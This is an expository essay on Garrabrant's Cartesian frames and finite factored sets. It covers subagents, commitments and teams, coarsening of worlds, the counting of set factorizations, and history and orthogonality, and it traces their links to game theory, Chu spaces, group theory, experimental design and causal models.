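A frame is what game theorists call a two-player game form, which *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic* (2014) describes as the rules of a game without the players' preferences. In 1982 the economists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied effectivity functions, which list the sets of outcomes that each coalition of players can force. In the standard version, a coalition is effective for a set of outcomes X if its members have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other players do.

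When the players are the agent and the environment, and the coalition contains only the agent, this is the definition of an ensurable set. A set is preventable if the agent is effective for its complement, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. Transposing the frame gives the sets that the environment can force.

Several of Garrabrant's basic facts about ensurable sets are also standard conditions on effectivity functions. One is that a coalition that can force X can also force any set containing X. Another is that if one coalition can force X and a separate coalition can force Y, together they can force both. Since nobody can force an impossible outcome, the environment can't prevent S if the agent can ensure it. Garrabrant states this as a fact about a frame and its transpose.

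Marc Pauly turned effectivity into a formal logic in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). In his notation, [C]φ means that coalition C can guarantee that φ is true. Garrabrant's ensurability is the two-player case where C contains only one player.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* credits game theory in general but mentions neither effectivity functions nor coalition logic. The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues cites Luce and Raiffa's textbook on games but not Moulin, Peleg or Pauly, though it also omits ensurable and observable sets. Vannucci had already linked Chu spaces to the work on effectivity functions. In *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004), he argued that virtually all the usual ways of writing down a game can be presented as Chu spaces, and cited Moulin and Peleg's paper. He returned to the subject in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024). The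 entries of his matrices take only two values, whereas the entries of a Cartesian frame are worlds.

Effectivity functions are also defined for any number of players. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends Garrabrant's definitions to several agents. However, its formulas for ensuring and preventing combine one agent's action with the environment but omit the other agents' choices, which the definition of effectivity covers explicitly.

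Observable sets are different, because an effectivity function doesn't contain enough information to identify them. To see this, add a column to the four-option umbrella frame in which the weather depends on the agent's policy:

| | rain | sun | reactive weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | umbrella, rain |
| never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
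| carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | umbrella, rain |
| carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | umbrella, sun |

Each new entry repeats a world already in its row, so the agent can force exactly the same sets as before. The environment can too, because the new column contains both sunny worlds, and the environment could already force any set containing those by choosing sun. Together the two players can still reach the same four worlds. The effectivity function is unchanged, but rain is no longer observable because the new column mixes rain and sun.

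The closest counterpart to observability is in the theory of extensive games, which specify the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. Garrabrant described much of his project as trying to recover this structure from the plain table of a game. The economists George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels worked on the same problem in 1993. They looked for signs of an information set in the table, meaning a point in the game where a player must move with limited knowledge. Their condition is that for any two of the player's strategies that could lead to that point, the player has another strategy that acts like the first against a certain set of opposing strategies and like the second against the rest.

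This is very close to Garrabrant's definition, except that it uses a set of columns instead of a set of worlds and compares payoffs instead of worlds. A player has no influence over which column the opponent picks, so a definition in terms of columns assumes from the start that the player can't control what it observes. Garrabrant's definition allows any set of worlds, including sets that the agent can control, so he needs the incompatibility theorem to prove that the agent can't control what it observes.

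## Subagents and levels of description

Garrabrant uses "subagent" for two kinds of relationship. A sales department is a subagent of its company, and a person who has promised not to drink is a subagent of the same person before the promise, who had one more option. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, he claimed that both relationships are best understood as a single concept, partly because one simple definition covers them.

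### One relation, defined three ways

The definition of a subagent uses a frame called ⊥ ("bottom"), whose agent picks the world directly. Its matrix has one column and one row for each world in W. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

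To translate this into matrices, recall that a morphism maps options forward and states backward. A morphism from C to ⊥ therefore maps the single state of ⊥ to some state e of C. The morphism condition then forces it to send each option a to the world a · e. So there is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each column of C, and likewise for D. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, following it with the morphism for column f of D gives the morphism for column h(f) of C. The definition therefore amounts to this:

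for every e in E, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f in F such that h(f) = e.

Garrabrant calls this the covering definition. Applying it means assigning a row of D to each option of C and writing the assigned rows as a new matrix. The assignment is part of a morphism if every column of the new matrix occurs in C. C is a subagent of D if each column of C appears in at least one matrix that passes this test, and different columns may appear in different matrices.

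If C has at least one state, the condition guarantees at least one morphism from C to D, so D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥. A frame with no states is a subagent of every frame, because it has no columns to cover.

The currying definition makes it easier to see why this relation describes parts and wholes. Let Z be a frame whose "worlds" are the options of D, so that Z's agent and environment jointly settle what D's agent does. If Z's agent picks x, Z's environment picks y and D's environment picks f, the resulting world is (x ⋄ y) ⋆ f, where ⋄ is the function of Z. Treating x as the agent's choice and (y, f) as the environment's state gives a frame over W, called D°(Z). C is a subagent of D if C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z.

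In Garrabrant's football example, D is the match from the team's point of view, and Z is the team from one player's point of view, with the player's teammates as the environment. D°(Z) is the match from that player's point of view, with teammates, rivals and referees in the environment.

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose C meets the covering condition. Let Z have the same options as C, let its states be the morphisms from C to D, and let option a and morphism (g, h) produce the option g(a) of D. The entry of D°(Z) for a and ((g, h), f) is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f) by the morphism condition. Every column of D°(Z) therefore matches a column of C, and by the covering condition every column of C is matched. The two frames are the same once duplicates are merged. Conversely, suppose C is D°(Z) for some Z. Each state y of Z gives a morphism from C to D that sends x to x ⋄ y and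 f to (y, f). Since every state of C has the form (y, f), these morphisms cover them all. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that duplicates do not affect this argument.

### A team of two

Suppose Ann and Ben have a car that won't start, and each can push or rest. On a flat road one person can move the car, but on a steep road it takes both. If a world records only whether the car moves, the team's frame is:

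| | flat | steep |
|---|---|---|
| both push | moves | moves |
| only Ann pushes | moves | stays |
| only Ben pushes | moves | stays |
| neither pushes | stays | stays |

In Ann's frame, Ben is part of the environment:

| | Ben pushes, flat | Ben pushes, steep | Ben rests, flat | Ben rests, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann pushes | moves | moves | moves | stays |
| Ann rests | moves | stays | stays | stays |

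The team controls whether the car moves, since it can have both members push or neither. Ann alone controls nothing, because each of her rows contains both outcomes.

Each of Ben's choices gives a morphism from Ann's frame to the team's. If Ben pushes, the morphism maps Ann's pushing to "both push" and her resting to "only Ben pushes", and it covers the two left columns of Ann's frame. If Ben rests, the morphism maps her options to "only Ann pushes" and "neither pushes", and it covers the two right columns. Together the morphisms cover all four columns, so Ann is a subagent of the team. One morphism would not be enough, because Ann's frame has three distinct columns and the team's has only two.

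Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the team. The definition requires three sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W. The member's frame has options X and states Y × Z, and the team's frame has options X × Y and states Z. Here X contains Ann's choices, Y contains Ben's and Z contains the two kinds of road.

A commitment produces an additive subagent, which faces the same environment with fewer options. For example, a driver who knows three roads and rules out the country road has two left. In the formal definition, both frames have states Z, the smaller frame's options X are a subset of the larger frame's options Y, and the same function fills in both matrices. As with multiplicative subagents, the frames only have to match this description up to biextensional equivalence, but here a single morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one works for every column.

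Garrabrant also found a test for membership that uses only the matrices C and D and does not require knowing who the teammates are. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when the morphisms from C to D, taken together, reach every column of C and every row of D. The proof builds a teammate whose options are the morphisms. When the member picks a and the teammate picks (g, h), the team does g(a). This teammate can differ from the real one, so the test can show that Ann could belong to the team without identifying Ben. In her case, the constructed teammate has an option that gets the car up a steep road whatever she does, and Ben has no such option.

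### The decomposition theorem

Every subagent is a member of a team that has made a commitment. Formally, C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of C₁.

The proof starts from the currying definition, which supplies a frame Z over the options of C₁ such that C₀ is equivalent to C₁°(Z). Deleting from C₁ the rows for any options that never appear in Z gives a frame C₂. Deleting rows is a commitment, so C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. C₁°(Z) doesn't use the deleted rows, so C₂°(Z) is the same matrix, and C₀ is equivalent to it. Every option of C₂ appears in Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ by the currying form of that definition. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive.

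Garrabrant's example is a group of children who can play baseball or football. If they choose football, they first commit to being a football team, and Alice the football player is then a member of that team. He conceded that separating commitment from membership may look less natural in other cases.

The theorem also weakens his argument that there is only one concept here. Since the general relation is exactly a commitment followed by membership, one could equally treat the two special relations as basic and "subagent" as a name for their combination. The general relation can even run in both directions. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

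| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | cake | cake |
| Alice picks pie | pie | pie |
| Alice delegates | cake | pie |

Alice is a member of the pair, which chooses between cake and pie. But if she commits to not delegating, her two columns become identical and merge, leaving the pair's frame. So the pair is also a subagent of Alice, although the two frames are not equivalent. Garrabrant compared Bob to a random bit hidden from the rest of the environment. He conjectured that finite frames are subagents of each other only when something like adding or removing randomized strategies turns one into the other. He already had a counterexample for infinite frames.

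A companion theorem breaks down morphisms similarly. A morphism from C to D exists exactly when deleting columns from C and rows from D can produce the same frame, up to duplicates. Given a morphism (g, h), this common frame has C's options, D's states and the entries a · h(f). Going from C to D therefore means first facing fewer possible states and then gaining options. These two steps explain the two kinds of strength that Garrabrant had found mixed together in the phrase "at least as strong".

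### Committing, assuming, externalizing and internalizing

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations on a frame:

| Operation | Change to the matrix | Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | keep only some rows | Ann and Ben agree to act alike |
| Assuming | keep only some columns | they take it that the road is flat |
| Externalizing | move part of the agent's choice to the environment | the team's frame becomes Ann's |
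| Internalizing | move part of the environment's choice to the agent | Ann's frame becomes the team's |

Committing produces an additive subagent, and externalizing produces a multiplicative one. Assuming, which removes the meteor from the umbrella carrier's frame, is committing applied to the transposed matrix. Repeating any of the four operations with the same choice has no further effect.

Externalizing uses a partition of the agent's options to split one choice into two. One party picks a part, and the other specifies in advance which option to take from each part. Grouping the team's four options by what Ann does gives two parts. If Ann picks the part, the environment has to specify both the road and how Ben will respond to each of her choices. The resulting frame has eight columns, and in some of them Ben copies Ann or does the opposite. Merging duplicates leaves only the three distinct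 columns of Ann's original frame.

If Ben is the remaining agent instead, he has four options, one for each way of responding to Ann's two choices, so in effect he moves second. The result of internalizing also depends on which choice comes first. Grouping Ann's four states by road and letting the agent choose within each group recovers the team's frame up to duplicates. Grouping them by what Ben does and letting the agent choose the group adds columns in which the road depends on Ben.

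Garrabrant used this asymmetry to describe time. In his example, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second, and then Yosef chooses the third. Yosef's frame has eight options, and the second digit is not observable in it because he can't base his first digit on Zoe's. Externalizing the first digit gives a frame for Yosef after he has chosen it. In this frame he has 16 options, one for each way of making the third digit depend on the first two, and the second digit is observable. Garrabrant proved that, in general, as time passes and more of the agent's choices move into the environment, the set of controllable facts can only shrink and the set of observable facts can only grow. This let him count the news that arrives in March as an observation after all. The order of events must still be supplied from outside the frame, as a sequence of partitions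 of W.

### Coarser worlds

The operations so far do not change the set of worlds W. A function p from W to a smaller set V changes the level of description by replacing every entry w with p(w), while the options and states stay the same. Every morphism is still a morphism after this replacement, so p gives a functor, a map between categories that preserves composition.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a snack. The agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment determines what is available:

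| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

All four columns differ. Suppose the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. Replacing each snack by its level makes the two columns without chocolate identical, and the two with chocolate identical as well. The biextensional collapse has only two states:

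| | fruit only | chocolate available |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Coarsening drops the kind of fruit, which made no difference to how much the agent enjoyed the snack.

A coarser description can also change what an agent can observe, because a conditional policy only has to reproduce the coarse worlds. Suppose the umbrella carrier must look outside to match the weather, and the worlds record whether she looked. Rain is then not observable, because the policy "carry if it rains, otherwise don't" would have to reproduce worlds in which she never looked. If the worlds don't record whether she looked, rain becomes observable. Garrabrant gives a similar example in which an agent can observe whether a number is prime only in the coarser description.

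Going from coarse to fine is harder, since "fruit" could become an apple or an orange. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same construction as in the currying definition. They take a second frame whose options are the coarse worlds and whose entries are fine ones. When the original frame's outcome is "fruit", an extra state of the environment determines which fruit.

### What was new

Several ingredients were standard. In a star-autonomous category, ⊥ is the object that defines duals, so the correspondence between morphisms to ⊥ and columns was already part of the theory. Applying a fixed function to every entry is also routine. Game theorists already treated a coalition as one player. The function on X × Y × Z in the multiplicative definition is a three-player game form.

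Category theory's own notion of a part is the subobject. A commenter on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* experienced in category theory pointed out that this notion is strictly narrower than Garrabrant's. For frames, a subobject corresponds to a single morphism that keeps the smaller frame's options distinct and covers all of its states. The driver with two roads is a subobject of the driver with three. Ann does not qualify, because no single morphism covers her three distinct columns. Subobjects therefore capture commitments, while Garrabrant's relation also includes members of teams.

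Chu-space theorists had singled out other special morphisms. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) includes a kind that defines when one logic is a sublogic of another. The sublogic relation rests on one morphism between the two logics, whereas Garrabrant's subagent relation allows a different morphism for each column. The paper also reports that Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman rediscovered Chu spaces in the 1990s as the basis of a theory of information flow, so Garrabrant was not the first to arrive at them from another subject.

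Subagency therefore appears to be a new definition on an existing object. The decomposition theorem and the test for membership are new theorems about it, though they follow from the definitions in a few lines. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that modelling how agents' actions relate to one another is new.

### Promised uses and missing parts

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that philosophers would apply the framework to Savage's problem of small worlds. The decision theorist Leonard Savage observed that people decide using simplified descriptions of their situation. The problem is to explain what guarantees that the best act in the simplified description would still be best in a more detailed one. Coarsening precisely defines how the two descriptions are related. But the snack example doesn't raise the problem, which arises when a single coarse outcome contains better and worse cases, because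 it merges only outcomes that the agent values equally.

Another proposed use concerned the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks had asked whether learning strategies that succeed for isolated individuals also succeed in groups. They counted a group as rational if all its members succeeded, so the group had no actions of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed combining the members into a superagent and judging it by the same standard as an individual. They contrasted this with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, where the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives. A superagent can have options that no member has, just as only the team can make sure the car moves.

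The paper also suggests asking whether a group's values match those of its members, and which members matter most for this. Another suggestion is to apply subagency to models in which a language evolves among cooperating agents. The paper does not carry out any of these applications.

The framework has no probabilities over the environment's states, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. It also lacks a theory of utility, which Garrabrant and colleagues expected to be easier to add, since the numbers in the snack example already serve as utilities. That example needs no probabilities because asking for chocolate is never worse, but the driver's choice between the seaside road and the highway depends on how likely rain is. As it stands, the framework can compare what a group and its members can do, but it can't determine whether either is rational.

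Garrabrant's longer list of open problems included reasoning by an agent that has not yet worked out the consequences of what it knows. Such reasoning fits badly with a fixed set of possible worlds. He also thought that someone better at category theory could rebuild the whole framework and greatly improve it.

### Later work

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connected frames to his own formalism, generalised models, which includes probabilities. A generalised model consists of a set of features, a set of possible situations described by those features, and a probability measure Q. Armstrong presented the formalism in *“Generalised” models* as a way to extend moral categories automatically. He was partly concerned with how concepts carry over when the underlying model changes, as in the shift from Newtonian physics to relativity.

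Armstrong translates a frame by taking all triples of an option a, a state e and a world w, and assigning positive probability to exactly those triples where a · e = w. A morphism of frames becomes a relation between two sets of triples. He proves that every frame and every morphism between frames arises in this way.

The translation has an advantage for levels of description, because coarsening is a morphism within Armstrong's category. With Cartesian frames, coarsening is a functor between two separate categories, the frames over W and the frames over V. In Armstrong's category, the probability of a coarse outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the fine outcomes it contains. His example is an agent who decides whether to go for a walk and which colour to think about, green or red, in a place that may have bears. Leaving the colour out of the description reduces the eight worlds to four.

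A frame specifies only which triples are possible, so the translation alone does not supply the missing probabilities. Many different measures Q fit the same frame. Q also assigns probabilities to the agent's own options, which Garrabrant treats as free choices.

One reader encoded the example from Garrabrant's introduction in Avalog, an automated theorem prover, and hoped it might eventually check proofs about frames. The reader described the result as still very basic. Another reader collected the posts' definitions on a reference page, *Cartesian frames definitions*, which lists the three forms of the subagent relation together.

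Later research that builds on subagency is hard to find. The 2024 paper on simulated optimizers took up ensuring and preventing. Herrmann, one of Garrabrant's two co-authors in 2021, continued to work on foundational questions in his dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), which starts from the relation between naturalism and decision theory.

Other researchers have since asked similar questions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary. If a person is holding a stick, for example, the boundary may include the stick or leave it out, and that choice changes quantities such as the best policy. The paper mentions cuts in a graph as one way to formalise a boundary, but leaves a precise construction of reference frames to further research. Cartesian frames are a plausible candidate for that construction,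 since their externalizing and internalizing operations already describe how to move something like the stick across the boundary.

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes, as a future extension, a category whose objects are triples of a world, an agent and an environment. Each triple represents one interaction and so corresponds to a single cell of a Cartesian frame. A morphism between triples describes how an interaction develops, whereas a morphism between frames compares everything two agents could do.

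## Factorizations of a set and the history of a variable

A Cartesian frame starts with the agent's options already separated from the states of the environment. For finite factored sets, Garrabrant starts with a set that has no coordinates and considers every way of assigning coordinates to it, each of which he calls a factorization.

### Partitions and factorizations

A factorization of a set S is a set of partitions of S, called factors, such that if we choose any one part from each factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. Garrabrant also requires each factor to have more than one part, because a partition with a single part doesn't distinguish between any elements, so including it would be like multiplying by 1.

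Garrabrant presents partitions and factorizations as duals. A partition expresses a set S as a disjoint union of nonempty parts, so their sizes add up to the size of S. A factorization expresses S as a product, so the numbers of parts in its factors multiply to the size of S. He defines a factorization by taking the definition of a partition and replacing subsets with partitions, "nonempty" with "nontrivial", and the disjoint union with the product.

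The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has three partitions into pairs:

- small/large: {0, 1} and {2, 3}
- even/odd: {0, 2} and {1, 3}
- inner/outer: {1, 2} and {0, 3}

Any two of them form a factorization. For small/large and even/odd, each combination of answers picks out one number:

| | even | odd |
|---|---|---|
| small | 0 | 1 |
| large | 2 | 3 |

This gives three factorizations. The fourth has a single factor, the partition into {0}, {1}, {2} and {3}, which is enough to identify every element. The three partitions into pairs do not form a factorization together, because they allow eight combinations of answers and there are only four numbers. For example, no number is small, even and inner.

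The partition into {0} and {1, 2, 3} can't be a factor in any factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}. Each part of a factor contains one element for every way of choosing one part from each of the other factors, so all its parts have the same size. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only one factorization, which has a single factor.

### Counting factorizations

Suppose we want k factors with n₁, …, nₖ parts, where these numbers multiply to n. Picture a grid with k axes of those lengths. There are n! ways to place the n elements in its cells, but many placements give the same factorization. Reordering the positions along an axis of length nᵢ only renames the parts of that factor, which accounts for nᵢ! placements. If m axes have the same length, exchanging them only lists the same factors in a different order, which accounts for another m!. The number of factorizations of this shape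 is therefore

n! / (n₁! · … · nₖ! · the product of m! over each repeated length).

Adding up all the ways to write n as a product of numbers greater than 1 gives the total:

| n | Shapes | Factorizations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4; 2 × 2 | 1 + 24/(2 · 2 · 2) = 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 6 | 6; 2 × 3 | 1 + 720/(2 · 6) = 1 + 60 = 61 |
| 8 | 8; 2 × 4; 2 × 2 × 2 | 1 + 40,320/(2 · 24) + 40,320/(8 · 6) = 1 + 840 + 840 = 1,681 |

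The number of factorizations of an n-element set varies irregularly with n because it depends on the divisors of n. A set of 23 elements has one factorization, and a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹. A set of six has more partitions (203) than factorizations (61), but a set of 12 has fewer partitions (about 4.2 million) than factorizations (about 13.6 million).

### Cartesian decompositions, rectangles and factor congruences

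Garrabrant looked for this sequence of totals in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database mathematicians use to check whether a sequence has come up before, and was surprised not to find it. He added it on 30 April 2021 as *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), describing it as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count partitions. In a talk that month, he said that the concept seemed natural to him and that nobody seemed to have really studied it.

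A missing sequence is weak evidence for this. The OEIS depends on people submitting sequences, and mathematicians can study a kind of object for years without publishing a count of them. Group theorists already had the definition. Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider used it in 2003 in *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups*. A permutation group is a collection of ways to shuffle a set, and they studied which ways of arranging the set as a grid are preserved by every shuffle in the group. They defined a Cartesian decomposition as a set of partitions such that any choice of one part from each partition gives parts with exactly one element in common. They also treated two grids as the same if they differ only in the names of the positions or the order of the axes, which is why the count above includes divisions.

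Their definition in that paper does not exclude the partition with one part. *Intransitive Cartesian decompositions preserved by innately transitive permutation groups* (2004) requires proper partitions and credits the concept to L. Kovács. *Group Embedding into Wreath Products* (2022) requires at least two parts in each partition and calls a decomposition with only one partition "trivial", as Garrabrant does.

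Combinatorialists had reached the idea the same way Garrabrant did, by looking for a version of integer factorization that applies to sets. In *On the arithmetic product of combinatorial species* (2005), Maia and Méndez called a factorization with two factors a rectangle and one with k factors a k-rectangle, and noted that the concept was equivalent to a Cartesian decomposition. They counted n!/(n₁! · … · nₖ!) k-rectangles for each list of sizes. Their formula lacks the last division because they kept the factors in order. They also allowed factors with one part.

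The OEIS already contained the corresponding count for two factors, *A121860*, which has a comment dated September 2006. Its terms for n = 4, 6 and 8 are 8, 122 and 1,682. Halving the first two gives Garrabrant's 4 and 61, because the older sequence counts each pair of factors in both orders. Halving the third gives 841, which is 840 less than Garrabrant's count because it omits the factorizations into three factors of two parts each.

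The unordered version was also within reach. Li (2007), in *Prime Graphs and Exponential Composition of Species*, counted graphs that cannot be written as a product of smaller graphs, and divided by k! when a factor occurs k times. Li's calculation uses series in which multiplying two terms multiplies the sizes they stand for. The same method applied to sets without any graph structure gives Garrabrant's sequence: the number of factorizations is n! times the coefficient of 1/nˢ in

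exp(1/(2! · 2ˢ) + 1/(3! · 3ˢ) + 1/(4! · 4ˢ) + …).

Each term in the brackets represents one factor, and the exponential divides every product of k terms by k! because the order of the factors doesn't matter. For n = 4 the coefficient is 1/24 + 1/8, and multiplying by 24 gives 4 factorizations.

Graphs also differ from the bare sets that Garrabrant factors. As Li recounts, Gert Sabidussi proved that a connected graph breaks down into prime graphs in only one way, up to isomorphism. In a product of two graphs, each edge changes only one coordinate. In a square with edges 0–1, 1–3, 3–2 and 2–0, this holds if the coordinates are small/large and even/odd, but not if they are small/large and inner/outer, since going from 0 to 2 changes both. The edges therefore determine which coordinates to use, whereas a bare set of four elements has three factorizations into pairs and no structure that favors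 one of them.

Universal algebra treats the same question for sets with operations, which it calls algebras. A congruence is a partition in which the parts containing an operation's inputs determine the part containing its output. Two congruences are a pair of factor congruences if every part of one shares exactly one element with every part of the other. The algebra is then the product of two smaller ones. If the set has no operations, every partition is a congruence, and a pair of nontrivial factor congruences is a factorization with two factors.

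Operations on a set narrow the choice of factorizations, just as edges do. The set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} has 60 factorizations with two factors, but only one of them respects addition modulo 6. One of its factors is whether a number is even or odd, and the other is the number's remainder when divided by 3.

Factorizations of a set were therefore already known, as were most of the results on counting them. The total number of unordered factorizations of a bare set may not have been published as a sequence before, but it follows directly from the earlier formulas. Garrabrant's contribution to the theory must therefore come from what he does with a factorization after choosing it.

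### History

Every partition X of S has a history, whether or not X is a factor. The history of X is the smallest set H of factors such that any two elements of S that agree on every factor in H lie in the same part of X. These are the factors one needs to know to work out the value of X.

With small/large and even/odd as factors, the history of small/large contains only small/large. The inner/outer partition is the exclusive-or of the two factors, since a number is inner if it is small and odd or large and even, and outer otherwise. Neither factor alone determines whether a number is inner or outer. Of the small numbers, 0 is outer and 1 is inner, and of the even numbers, 0 is outer and 2 is inner. The history of inner/outer therefore contains both factors.

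A smallest set of factors that determines X always exists, because if two sets of factors, C and D, each determine X, then so do the factors they share. To see why the shared factors are enough, take two elements s and t that agree on all of them, and form a third element r with the coordinates of s for the factors in C and the coordinates of t for the rest. Then r agrees with s on C, so r and s have the same value of X. It also agrees with t on D, so r and t have the same value of X. Therefore s and t have the same value of X.

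Garrabrant calls the operation that builds r a chimera function, because it fuses properties of different elements. The operation works only because a factorization has an element for every combination of coordinates. If the set contained only the strings 00 and 11, the first bit alone would determine the string, and so would the second, but the intersection of these two sets of bits is empty and would not determine it. The same problem arises when one conditions on an event, so conditional history needs a more complicated definition.

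A constant has an empty history, and the history of a factor contains only that factor. If one variable is coarser than another, its history is a subset of the other's. The history of two variables taken together is the union of their histories.

The set of inputs that a function depends on is also an old idea. In the theory of Boolean functions, these inputs are the function's essential or relevant variables. If we write X as a function of the coordinates, the history of X is the set of coordinates that the function depends on. Garrabrant added definitions of independence and order in time that compare these sets.

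### Orthogonality and "before"

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains something more. The histories of the three partitions into pairs depend on the factorization:

| Factors | History of small/large | History of even/odd | History of inner/outer |
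|---|---|---|---|
| small/large, even/odd | small/large | even/odd | both factors |
| small/large, inner/outer | small/large | both factors | inner/outer |
| even/odd, inner/outer | both factors | even/odd | inner/outer |
| the single factor | that factor | that factor | that factor |

As with the two-bit strings earlier, the choice of factors determines the order. Even/odd is strictly before inner/outer in the first row and strictly after it in the second. With the single factor, all three variables have the same history, so each is before the other two but not strictly before them, and no two are orthogonal.

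"Before" can also be defined through orthogonality alone. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If the history of X contains a factor that the history of Y lacks, that factor is a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant considers this a natural interpretation of time and thinks it holds beyond his own framework.

Statisticians who design experiments already used the words "factor" and "orthogonal" in similar senses. If a farmer tests two fertilizers and three varieties of seed on six plots, with each combination on one plot, then fertilizer and variety are the factors of a factorization of the set of plots. In the simplest case, statisticians call two partitions orthogonal when each part of one is spread across the parts of the other in proportion to their sizes. Variables with disjoint histories always meet this condition.

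The converse fails. Inner/outer is orthogonal to both small/large and even/odd in the statisticians' sense, because half of the inner numbers are even and half are small, and the same is true of the outer numbers. But when small/large and even/odd are the factors, inner/outer is orthogonal to neither in Garrabrant's sense. Statisticians call inner/outer the interaction of the two factors, and some experiments use it to assign a third treatment, so that they can use four plots instead of eight.

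Counting elements amounts to giving each one the same probability, so the statisticians' definition allows the coincidence described earlier for two fair coins. Garrabrant's definition rules it out because it depends on the coordinates, not the counts. As a result, if X and Y are each orthogonal to Z, then X and Y together are orthogonal to Z. The statisticians' relation lacks this property, since small/large and even/odd are each orthogonal to inner/outer but together determine it.

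### The Game of Life

The main example in *Finite Factored Sets*, the slides for Garrabrant's 2021 talk, is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. S is the set of all complete runs from starting boards with 2n + 1 rows and columns. Since the rules are deterministic, the starting board fixes the whole run, so S has 2 to the power (2n + 1)² elements. Garrabrant uses one factor for each cell of the starting board, recording whether that cell starts alive. He considers only later cells whose state the starting board determines, to avoid questions about what lies beyond the edge.

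Whether a particular cell is alive after t steps is a variable. Its history is the square block of starting cells at most t rows and t columns away. For one step the block has 9 cells, and for two steps 25. A history contains only factors that are needed, so Garrabrant built small patterns to check that every cell in the block makes a difference in some run.

The conditions for order and orthogonality then follow from the geometry of the blocks. A cell's state at one step is strictly before another cell's state at a later step if the distance between the cells, in both rows and columns, is at most the number of steps between the two states. Two states are orthogonal if their cells are further apart, in rows or in columns, than the sum of their step numbers. For example, after one step, the states of two cells in the same row are not orthogonal if the cells are two columns apart, because their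 blocks share three starting cells. If the cells are three columns apart, the blocks don't overlap, so the states are orthogonal.

Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones. In relativity, the past light cone of an event contains everything that could have sent a signal to it at or below the speed of light. If one event could have influenced a second, the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, and a history corresponds to the slice of the cone at the starting time.

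The analogy works for single cells but not for the whole board. The whole starting board has every factor in its history, and so does the whole board one step later, since each starting cell affects some cell in it. Neither board is therefore strictly before the other, although one comes a step earlier in the game.

The order also depends on choosing starting cells as factors. Let P and Q be neighbouring starting cells, and replace the factor for P with "are P and Q in the same state?" The result is still a factorization, because Q and the answer together determine P. But the history of P now contains both the factor for Q and the new factor, while the history of Q contains only the factor for Q, so Q is strictly before P even though both belong to the same starting board.

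### Background variables without arrows

The starting cells closely resemble the background variables in Pearl's structural causal models. In these models, an equation gives each variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a background variable. The background variables represent everything the model leaves out, and in the basic version they are independent of one another. Since the arrows from causes to effects form no loops, one can substitute the equations into each other until every variable is a function of background variables alone, so the background variables work as factors.

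In the earlier example of rain and wet pavement, we can use three factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. The probabilities of "yes" are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The set S has eight elements, but an observer who sees only the rain and the pavement can distinguish just four cases. The history of rain contains only the first factor and the history of the wet pavement contains all three, so rain is strictly before the wet pavement. The rival model has one factor for whether the pavement is wet and two for whether it would rain if the pavement were wet or dry, so the wet pavement is strictly before rain.

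Garrabrant's slides pair "before" with a directed path between two nodes in Pearl's graphs, and orthogonality with the lack of a common ancestor. The match is not exact, because the factors don't preserve the arrows. Suppose the pavement is wet exactly when it rains, and people slip exactly on those days. In one model the wet pavement causes the slipping, and in another the rain causes it directly. Substituting the equations into one another reduces both models to the same function of one background variable, so rain, wet pavement and slipping are the same partition in the factored set. But drying the pavement by hand would prevent the slipping only in the first model, so predicting the effect of an intervention requires the separate equations that the substitution removed.

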